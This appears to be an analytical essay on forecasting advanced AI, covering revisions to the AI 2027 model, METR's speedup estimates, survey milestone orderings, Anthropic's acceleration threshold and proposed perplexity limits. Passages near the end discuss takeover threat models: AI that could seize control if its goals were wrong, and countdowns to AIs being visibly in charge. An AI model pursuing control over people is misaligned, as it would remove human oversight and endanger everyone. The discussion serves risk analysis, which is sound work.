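When the team reproduced the *AI 2027* scenario in its model, AI reached that speedup only around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update. The measure that had been furthest behind the scenario in August was now about five months ahead of it. Events in those three months can hardly explain such a reversal, so most of it must have come from a different, perhaps better, estimate of something that was already happening.

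All of the forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, so his date moved about a year earlier. Lifland's must have moved at least two years earlier, because in August he had put even the Automated Coder in January 2030.

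To get new dates, the team ran the existing model with many different settings and kept only the runs that matched the speedup inferred from METR. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. They also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
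| Growth in AI's help with software research per capability point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |

The research-taste method gives 2027 even though it assumes that AI won't speed up progress any further, so the forecast depends less on a future intelligence explosion than it appears to. It still depends on the recent pace continuing and on a guess about how much AI's research taste has to improve.

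The filtered runs deserve more caution because keeping only the runs that match a figure treats that figure as certain, and METR was quite unsure about both the acceleration and AI's share of it. Suppose the model gives a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more and a 96% chance to a smaller one. If METR's findings are ten times as likely under the larger speedup as under a smaller one, the probability of the larger speedup rises to only 29%. If they are a hundred times as likely, it rises to 81%. Someone who trusts the old model would therefore still give smaller speedups a substantial probability.

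The team had good reason not to trust the old model that much, but this also weakens the filtered forecast. A run that passes the filter has the right speedup in November 2026, but possibly for the wrong reason, and the later dates it predicts depend on what produced the speedup. When the team also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because most runs that reached 1.7 in November had been accelerating faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months.

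### Why did the model miss?

Lifland and colleagues looked for both wrong settings and missing mechanisms in the model, but they called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates concerns coding by AIs close to the Automated Coder. The model is sensitive to this stage because it assumes that the coding tasks left to people slow down the rest. If people can work around those tasks more easily than the model assumes, AI will speed up research a lot before it can replace a coding staff.

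AI may also have better research taste than the team thought. In the typical run that passed the filter, AI already matched the median researcher's taste in September 2026. Preliminary results in August from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, gave some sign of this. Claude Opus 5 performed as well as human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his settings for research taste in response, and the results also influenced Halstead's first set of estimates. But choosing well among checkable options is easier than deciding what a company should study, and Anthropic still reported that Claude was much weaker at choosing research goals.

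Some of the model's inputs were also out of date. Halstead noted in August that the team hadn't updated its projections of chips and staff since December, although he now expected more investment in AI than he had then. If Anthropic had more chips for experiments than the team assumed, research would have sped up without any extra help from AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes this the main rival explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. Using Redwood Research's formula, he calculates the effect of giving researchers twice as many experiment chips as the old trend would have:

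$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 2^{0.45}+\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 1.24.$$

Overall progress would be 24% faster with no change in labour. Tadepalli also argues that a company whose researchers become more productive should buy more experiment chips, since each chip is then worth more. This economic argument is convincing, though it would make AI an indirect cause of the extra chips. The model should still treat chips and AI labour separately, because a company can run short of chips while AI labour keeps growing.

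He also thinks the labour uplift must be much smaller than Anthropic's employees report. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, then under the same formula Anthropic should rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than lose its AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the latest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers into a labour uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

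The OpenAI survey's trade-off question is better than asking "how much faster are you?" because it makes people think about what they would lose. But it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI may have gained less from AI than Anthropic. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher. If he is roughly right, the August model was less wrong than its authors now believe, and they have overcorrected.

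### Outside forecasts and a company's goal

Outside forecasts have also been far apart. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that combined forecasts from the websites Metaculus and Manifold gave even odds of human-level AI by 2030, and that the boldest predictions from Anthropic and OpenAI were for 2027 or 2028. The 2023 survey of AI academics had given much later dates. These forecasts use different definitions of human-level AI, so their dates are only roughly comparable.

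The project's own dates weren't unusually early at that point, since Lifland put even the Automated Coder in 2032. By November 2026, the project's forecasters gave roughly even odds that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028, close to what the AI companies had been predicting. Those dates are still in the future, so this doesn't yet show that the companies were right.

OpenAI set a date for a much easier milestone. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an internal goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Whether the company met the first goal depends on what counts as an intern. If an intern is an AI that noticeably speeds up researchers, OpenAI seems to have met the goal, judging by how much staff and compute its researchers would give up to keep their AI. The evidence is weaker if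 an intern must complete a whole project alone, because AI completes much shorter tasks in OpenAI's real work than METR's tests would suggest.

The goal is also weak evidence about forecasting in general, because OpenAI could direct people and chips towards meeting it, as chipmakers did with Moore's law. OpenAI described the milestone loosely enough that people could disagree about whether it had been met.

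### One bad input or a bad method?

The project's revisions might suggest that nobody can date these milestones. In December 2025, its model put full coding automation three to five years later than before. Eleven months later, the same team expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, within about a year. Cotra has moved even further, from putting the median at about 2050 in 2020 to writing in November 2026 that a naive extrapolation of the new acceleration would imply superintelligence within a year.

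The largest changes in forecast dates mostly have an identifiable cause. The 2020 change came from a revised estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. The December 2025 and November 2026 changes came from revised estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of the research itself. Changing the estimate of this speedup could have moved the forecasts by years, even with the same milestones and most of the same equations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues more generally that small differences in acceleration can produce large differences in dates. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, when AI companies were already describing their internal progress.

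Calling this one bad input is slightly generous, because the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder and the estimated doubling time also changed. Critics of milestone forecasts had said that forecasters would get the feedback from AI to research wrong. Modeling this feedback was better than leaving it out, but the forecasters still had no reliable value for it.

The ranges did better than the medians, though not very well. In December 2025 Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. The medians he gave in April and August fall well within that range. But a superhuman AI researcher must also be an Automated Coder, so his November forecast implies an Automated Coder sometime in 2027, close to the early end of his old range. Cotra's model had also given less than a 10% chance to the dates that later became typical. Two surprises in the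 same direction suggest that forecasters should give more weight to early dates. But the original *AI 2027* model erred in the opposite direction, so moving every forecast earlier would be a poor fix.

A good measurement of today's speedup would narrow the dates for the superhuman AI researcher more than the dates for later milestones. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post, adapts the project's model by splitting research taste into two skills, predicting which small-scale results will hold up in large training runs and judging whether a measured improvement is useful in the real world. The second skill is harder to test, and nobody has measured how fast AI is improving at it. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model's date for top-expert-dominating AI is June 2027. If AI improves a sixth as fast at the second skill, the date is February 2029.

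## Do the milestones keep their order and their meaning?

Many forecast dates, like ronbodkin's, depend on which skills AI acquires first, and forecasters have mostly had to guess the order. One large set of these guesses is now old enough to compare with what has happened.

### An order that mathematics upset

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Respondents estimated when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI, with about 250 people answering for each task. A task counted as feasible once a leading lab could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the lab chose to. The table gives some of the later dates. Each is the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance that the task would be feasible.

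| Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 |
| Do a machine learning study and write a publishable paper | 2042 |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2045 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 |

Respondents expected AI to beat people at every task three years before it solved a famous open problem. This order is possible, because an AI could be better than every living mathematician and still fail to solve a problem that none of them has solved.

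The opposite happened. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had already released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the equations of fluid flow.

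AI therefore reached the mathematics milestone about 24 years before the median date, but it still can't do every human task. Someone who moved both dates earlier but kept the survey's three-year gap would conclude that machines surpassed people at everything in 2023, the year of the survey.

A strict judge could say that AI hasn't reached the milestone yet. The full wording, in the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". In a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), Alpöge describes himself as "working with Claude". But it is hard to believe that AI will need until 2050 to do this without Alpöge's input.

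A more recent panel expected a much longer wait, even though its condition was easier to meet. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median forecast of 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. One early success doesn't refute that forecast. But if the experts thought the chance was the same every year, their forecast implies only about a 6% chance of success in the first year, which is when it happened.

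### Why skills arrive unevenly

Respondents in 2023 seem to have assumed that AI's weaknesses at the time would persist. They expected it to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it reached either mathematical milestone. The Riemann proof came three years after the survey, so that gap was wrong regardless of when AI writes a bestseller. In April 2024, a widely read review of AI progress still listed competition mathematics among AI's weaknesses. Three months later, a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

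The repeated survey shows the same oversight. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected AI to do every task moved 13 years earlier, while their date for AI to prove publishable theorems hardly changed. They had noticed that AI was improving quickly but did not expect this to help much with mathematics.

Mathematics turned out to suit AI because a computer can check a proof, so an AI can learn from its own attempts. An AI can also use methods no person would have the patience for. Williams thinks the Riemann proof is probably longer than all the Lean code humans have written. Wiring a house has neither advantage, because every house is different and mistakes are slow and expensive to find.

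How hard people find a task is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. At the start of 2026, Cotra noted on Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5 could not run a vending machine at a profit. AI agents could already beat experts at many one-off tasks, but were bad at learning on the job and remembering what mattered over a long project.

AI researchers also expected their own work to be among the last that AI could take over. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last, they chose computing and mathematical jobs more often than any other category, and they expected AI to be able to replace surgeons before AI researchers. This may be because they knew more about the difficulties of their own job than about those of surgery.

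Two years later, a smaller group expected almost the reverse order. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of these, 17 described AI mastering programming first and then moving on to AI research. One said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine learning research. The two groups aren't directly comparable, since Field and colleagues recruited some participants because they had written about self-improving AI. Still, if the expected order can change this much in two years, it is a weak basis for estimating the date of one milestone from the date of another.

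AI did very little AI research during most of this period, so the feedback loop can't explain why the survey got the order wrong. If AI speeds up progress to five times the human pace, two milestones that would have been five years apart are one year apart, so putting them in the wrong order causes a smaller error in the dates. But anyone who was waiting for one as a warning of the other has much less time to react.

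### Could the first superhuman coder already be a researcher?

By definition, a superhuman AI researcher can't arrive before a superhuman coder, but the two arrive together if coding is the last skill AI masters. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this a 15% chance.

Their main reason was Moravec's paradox and the general difficulty of guessing which skills will be harder for AI. They also described two ways it could happen. Training on code might carry over to research without further work, because training on one task often improves performance on others. Or a great engineer and a great scientist might need the same habits, such as making plans and noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know. An AI that had those habits and had read the scientific literature would be good at both jobs.

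Kokotajlo and Lifland thought it more likely, at 55%, that the first superhuman coder would lack research skills because it hadn't been trained in them. Developers would then have to build new training exercises, such as predicting an experiment's result before running it or managing a team of AI coders. Judging the answers might be difficult, but they pointed out that some coding skills are also hard to grade, such as writing code that does what the scientist in charge intended. The methods that had worked for those skills might work for research with some adjustment. They gave the remaining 30% to cases where AI needed a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from far less data.

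The 15% estimates how likely forecasters are to be wrong about what is hard. If anything, the mathematics and Claude Opus 5's strong results on tests of research taste, which came before AI could replace a coding staff, make that estimate look low. But choosing research goals, where Claude is still weak, may be the part of the job that takes longest.

### A proof nobody can read

AI can also reach a milestone without demonstrating what people expected. Someone who chose a famous open problem as a milestone probably thought that solving it would require deep insight and teach mathematicians something. We now have a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but we don't understand why it is. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to turn the proof into ordinary mathematical writing. The result ran to more than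 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

AI also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts have worked through that proof, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) contrasts it with other recent AI proofs in this respect. The result is less famous, but it is better evidence of the kind of insight that such a forecaster had in mind.

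### Two definitions, 69 years apart

The 2023 survey asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about whether AI could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt it, and both excluded jobs where being human is part of the point, such as jury service.

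An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But respondents as a group gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants, AI researchers and which job AI would take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people of obstacles they overlook when thinking about "every task". Some may also have pictured robots doing physical work, or firms actually replacing their staff, despite the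 instructions.

Another survey answer makes 2116 look even stranger. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. If high-level machine intelligence arrived in 2047, AI would then probably be able to take over every occupation by 2077, 39 years before the median date of 2116. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence much later than 2047 could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

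Even with a single definition, the format of the question mattered a lot. People who estimated the chance of high-level machine intelligence by given years implied a 50% chance after 34 years. Those who instead named the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away.

Asking more people wouldn't solve this problem, because a large sample averages out individual mistakes but not a misunderstanding that the wording causes in most readers. The gap is also much larger than the effect of acceleration in Davidson's 2023 model. Adding the feedback loop moved that model's median by ten years, while replacing "tasks" with "occupations" moved the survey's median by 69 years. A survey date for "human-level AI" is therefore of limited use even when the exact question is given, and of little use when it isn't.

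### From superhuman coder to Automated Coder

Specialist forecasters define their milestones more carefully, but they also change them. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of a superhuman coder required that a company be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI coders as it had human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. Together, the AI coders could do 900 times as much coding as the human researchers could if each were as fast as that programmer.

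The Automated Coder only has to match the company's coders working without AI, and the AI Futures Project used the coders of December 2025 as the standard. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues described the milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

The change makes headline dates harder to compare. With Lifland's settings, the December model put the Automated Coder in late 2030 and the superhuman coder in December 2031. The comparison is rough, because the 2030 date is a median over many runs and the 2031 date comes from a single run with median settings. But it suggests that choosing the easier milestone makes the headline date about a year earlier, even if nobody's expectations of AI have changed.

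Forecasters still had to link the new definition to something they could measure. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether an Automated Coder needed a time horizon of one month or 100 years. Those are about ten doublings apart, or almost three and a half years at four months per doubling. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to the milestone.

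That doubt makes sense if even long test tasks leave out parts of a programmer's job. A programmer also has to know what colleagues want, remember why the team rejected a design last year, and notice when the team is solving the wrong problem. An AI might complete self-contained tasks of almost any length and still be bad at these things. This is a good reason to stop using the time horizon as the threshold, but it doesn't show that the milestone is badly defined.

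### Labels that blur as AI gets closer

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do almost everything, has kept its meaning less well. One forecaster compares it to a cloud, which has a clear outline from far away but no visible edge up close. In 2015 it hardly mattered which definition of AGI people used, because no AI came close to meeting any of them. By the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball was arguing that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, while Cotra and others disagreed. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term.

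One forecaster proposes watching for AI that could change civilisation, such as AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, leave half of all people permanently unemployable, or double the worldwide rate of technological progress. A critic replied that these examples are as vague as AGI and could happen at very different times. People might argue for years about whether someone was permanently unemployable or only unemployed, just as they have argued about AGI.

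The forecaster accepted this but thought precise milestones had a worse problem. To use a predicted date for AI that can replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, you would need a second forecast of how that date relates to what you care about, such as the deadline for making AI safe. The last few jobs could also delay the milestone for years without making the world any safer, if they stay with humans because the law requires a person or because clients want one.

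Both have a point, and the right trade-off depends on what the forecast is for. A bet needs a milestone that everyone can check. Someone deciding what to work on for the next ten years can accept a vague one if it is about the right thing.

Cotra makes this argument explicitly. She studies whether AI could take over the world, so she proposes watching for a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AIs that, together with the robots, factories and power plants they depend on, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would also destroy themselves. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

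Her milestone is easy to picture, and it exposes disagreements that a phrase like "virtually all cognitive tasks" can hide. But she expects a period when robots are everywhere and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are essential. She also thinks AI could take control while it still depended on people for physical work, so the milestone isn't a safe deadline even for her own purpose. It would probably come too late for someone interested in the feedback loop, since AI could do all AI research well before robots could run a chip factory.

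### Has recursive self-improvement begun?

By late 2026, people were having a similar argument about recursive self-improvement. Field and colleagues found that researchers used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" to mean roughly the same thing but disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast.

Even the automation of AI research has a broad and a narrow definition. The broad one, which Field and colleagues used in the interviews, includes any AI that could meaningfully contribute to developing leading models. Eth and Davidson's earlier, narrow definition required an AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. AI doesn't yet meet the narrow definition, but if METR is right about Anthropic, it met the broad one by October 2026.

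Mowshowitz accepts that recursive self-improvement has no exact starting time but still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun. By then, humans are increasingly out of the loop, progress is accelerating, and people should expect the acceleration to continue for at least what would once have been many years of progress.

That last condition is a problem because it is itself a forecast. Suppose two people watch the same events at an AI company. One thinks the returns to research are above 1, and the other thinks they are below 1 and the acceleration will soon fade. They will disagree about whether the milestone has arrived, and no measurement made that day could settle the disagreement.

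The conditions can also be met separately. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while people were still running the research, and progress could slow down even after AI takes over all the research. A forecaster who gives one date for "recursive self-improvement" has assumed that automation and lasting acceleration happen together, which is much of what is in dispute.

Mowshowitz advises specifying which event a countdown refers to. He distinguishes the time until an AI has certain abilities, until it affects the physical world, until it has taken over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AIs are visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. He notes that only the last has a clear boundary.

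### What a company would do

The strongest reply to these objections is to define milestones by a choice. The later definition of the Automated Coder, for example, depends on whether the company would rather lose its programmers or its AI. This definition doesn't need a list of everything programmers do, so it still makes sense when their tasks change. It also covers skills that tests miss, because the company will want to keep its programmers if they do something essential that AI can't.

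A milestone such as an AI company being able to do without its programmers is directly relevant to the pace of research, because the company would no longer be limited by how many programmers it can hire. Connecting a solved mathematics problem or a passed exam to the pace of research takes a further argument.

Forecasters can also track such a choice before the milestone arrives. OpenAI ran a similar survey about giving up headcount to keep its latest models, but headcount includes more than programmers, and the alternative was an older model that could also code. A company could run a survey every few months asking what share of its programmers it would give up to avoid losing AI entirely. If it published the results, outsiders could tell that the Automated Coder was near as the share approached 100%.

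Actual dismissals would be a much worse measure. A company might keep programmers it no longer needed because of employment law, out of loyalty, or because it wanted people to check the AI's work. It might also run out of money and dismiss programmers it still needed.

The definition is also weak because the programmers can change. At a company where AI writes nearly all the code, engineers may get out of practice and understand the code less. The company could then prefer its AI to its staff partly because the staff had become worse at working alone. The December 2025 wording avoids this by comparing the AI with programmers of that time, working without AI. Using that comparison in 2028 would require a record of how productive those programmers were, and METR's trouble finding willing participants shows that such a record is already hard to get.

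## What do companies and forecasters use besides dated milestones?

A company can also watch the pace of progress directly, without first deciding which capability matters. Anthropic does this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of its models. As Cotra summarizes the July 2026 version, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold:

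1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research.
2. The cause is plausibly AI's automation of AI research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This threshold doesn't require anyone to guess which skills AI will acquire first. An AI that doubled the pace of progress would cross it even if it hadn't reached any of the usual milestones. The threshold also keeps its meaning when researchers' jobs change. But to apply it, Anthropic has to know how fast progress used to be, measure how fast it is now, and work out why the pace changed.

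### The baseline, the measure and the cause

Whether the pace of progress has doubled can depend on the choice of baseline. On Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI, the old trend was about 15 points a year and the recent one is 29, which is almost double. But the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace, which may be higher than the average. If Anthropic had kept up 18 points a year for part of the earlier period, a doubling would mean 36 points a year, and the recent pace would be only 1.6 times the baseline. The result therefore depends on how long a fast stretch has to last to count as "sustained".

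Any measure based on finished models also lags, because a model's score reflects research from the months before its release, when researchers had only older models to help them. Anthropic can act before an acceleration shows up in the scores because of the words "or expects", but it would then be relying on a forecast again.

Establishing the cause is harder still. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists four reasons for not crediting an earlier acceleration to AI:

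- Interviews traced the gains to particular advances by human researchers.
- The measured slope reflected the work that went into building the model, not the model's own contribution.
- A roughly fourfold gain in productivity was well below what a doubling of progress would require.
- Early claims of large research successes by AI didn't hold up when Anthropic investigated them.

The interviews and the investigations are good evidence because they concern individual cases. They could still miss some of AI's help, since a researcher may have had the winning idea but tested it only because AI made testing easy. The argument from productivity is weaker because it depends on the labour exponent. If software produced two thirds of earlier progress, a fourfold labour uplift raises the overall pace 1.7-fold with an exponent of 0.5, which is not enough, and 2.1-fold with an exponent of 0.7, which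 is enough.

The policy's wording also leaves open whether AI has to account for the whole doubling or only be its main cause. Suppose the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed for October 2026. AI alone would then have raised the pace 1.8-fold, and Anthropic would have crossed the threshold only if being the main cause is enough.

### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

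Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and other evidence from after the model's release suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields.

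METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of a large acceleration before AI automates all of AI research. A threshold on pace can detect such an acceleration before the milestone of full automation is reached.

By August, the pace had become difficult to measure. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic judged the pace not to have doubled yet, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The company expressed more doubt in the unpublished version of its report, which, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

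On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, thought the company had already crossed it.

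These statements differ less than they seem to. The best public estimate of the speedup was 1.9, with a margin of error too wide to say with confidence whether the true figure was above or below 2. The estimate was also changing, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier. Some of the rise since then came from adding unreleased models to the data, so it doesn't show that research sped up by that much in six weeks.

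If the threshold is meant as an early warning, a better rule would be to act once a company can no longer rule out a doubling. Anthropic's private estimate in August would already have met that condition. This rule would produce more false alarms, which is a serious problem only if the precautions are burdensome.

Outside review also takes time. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to July 15, and that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review. METR's review came out 16 weeks after that cutoff. If the pace of progress doubles, a company does in 16 weeks what used to take 32, so a review that takes as long as before falls further behind the models it covers.

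### Limiting how well a model predicts text

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity as the measure.

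Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at each of $N$ places in a text, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight words. A lower number means better prediction. (In practice, models predict word fragments, so a fair comparison has to correct for how each model divides up the text.)

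A company can calculate this measure faster than it can check Anthropic's threshold, because the company doesn't need a historical baseline or have to work out what caused the improvement. Unlike a benchmark, the measure also doesn't run out of hard questions. But it is only loosely related to human ability. Language models overtook people at guessing the next word years ago, when they were still far worse than people at most jobs.

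Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could double a model's perplexity, making it look much weaker, by altering it to give every correct word half its previous probability. The model could still rank the possible words in the same order, and the company could undo the change after the test.

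Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This training can make a model much better at programming or mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Models with the same perplexity would then become more and more capable. The Lucas critique applies here too, because the relationship between perplexity and ability that makes perplexity useful comes from a period when nobody had a reason to get around a perplexity limit.

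Gaming is mainly a problem for rules that companies have to obey. A more basic problem for forecasters is that perplexity is a poor measure of how much research an AI can do.

### Signs of a fast or slow feedback loop

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 on how to tell where the automation of AI research is heading. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four possibilities:

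- Explosion: AI does more and more of the research, and the gains compound.
- Fizzle: AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep progress accelerating.
- Amdahl's law: a few tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest.
- Expanding pie: progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

They propose three kinds of indicators, which cover AI's general abilities, its scores on research benchmarks, and what happens inside AI companies. The table lists what one would expect to see for each indicator.

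| Indicator | Fast feedback loop | Slow feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | AI completes projects of many months, and each doubling comes sooner | The time horizon grows steadily or levels off |
| Messy tasks, with vague goals or results that are hard to measure | AI masters them soon after the tidy ones | AI stays far behind on them |
| Learning on the job | AI picks up new work from little data | Each new kind of work needs its own training data |
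| Research benchmarks, from engineering and experiments up to ideas and strategy | AI moves up the levels faster and faster | AI stalls at ideas or strategy |
| R&D spending | Most computing power goes to experiments that AI designed | People still design most experiments |
| Employment | Companies stop hiring engineers, then scientists | Companies keep hiring both |
| Delegated tasks | AI would deserve first authorship of most improvements | AI does small tasks that people check |
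| The work left to people | It shrinks | New tasks replace the automated ones |
| Internal and public models | The gap between them widens | The gap stays about the same |
| Measured research progress | Efficiency doubles in less and less time | Doublings take as long as before, or longer |
| Researchers' impressions | AI decides what to try next | AI carries out people's ideas |

Several of these measures would look the same in an explosion and a fizzle, because AI takes over the research in both. Employment, spending and delegated tasks show how much AI does, but not whether the feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate progress. To judge that, a forecaster has to compare the amount of research with the improvement it produces. If AI tripled the research done per year but efficiency didn't double any faster, that would be good evidence of a fizzle. The work left to people is the best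 sign of an expanding pie.

The indicators also differ in how early they warn of change. Toner and colleagues expect benchmark scores to change first, because AI can do a task before companies rely on it. But they knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, the two highest levels. P-Zero Research's tests of research taste have since filled part of that gap. Employment could be the last to change, since in a very fast takeoff AI might sideline researchers before the company dismissed them.

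A wide gap between internal and public models is especially hard to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was withholding a model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. A company might withhold a model to protect a research advantage, or because the model is dangerous or too expensive to serve to customers. Whatever the reason, a trend drawn from public models alone will lag behind the company's internal models.

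Sceptics and people who expect rapid progress may disagree even when they have good data. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI that struggles to use a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic takes this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects rapid progress blames poor software tools that developers will soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, the sceptic can say that those tasks were the easy ones to specify and check. Both sides could make the evidence more useful by writing down in advance which results would change their minds.

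Most of the data belongs to the companies. Participants at the workshop generally wanted more disclosure, but disagreed about how much should be compulsory. Employees now share information with governments informally, and legal duties to disclose could backfire if lawyers then stopped them from doing so.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

People can also make a forecast wrong by acting on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the speed of recent AI progress as one of two reasons to slow down. If companies slow down because forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and it arrives in 2029, the forecast will look bad even though it may have been right about what would have happened without the slowdown.

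The AI Futures Project avoids some of this problem by giving dates that apply only if nobody deliberately slows development. But if somebody does, checking those dates requires estimating how much the slowdown delayed progress.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the project's forecasting model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

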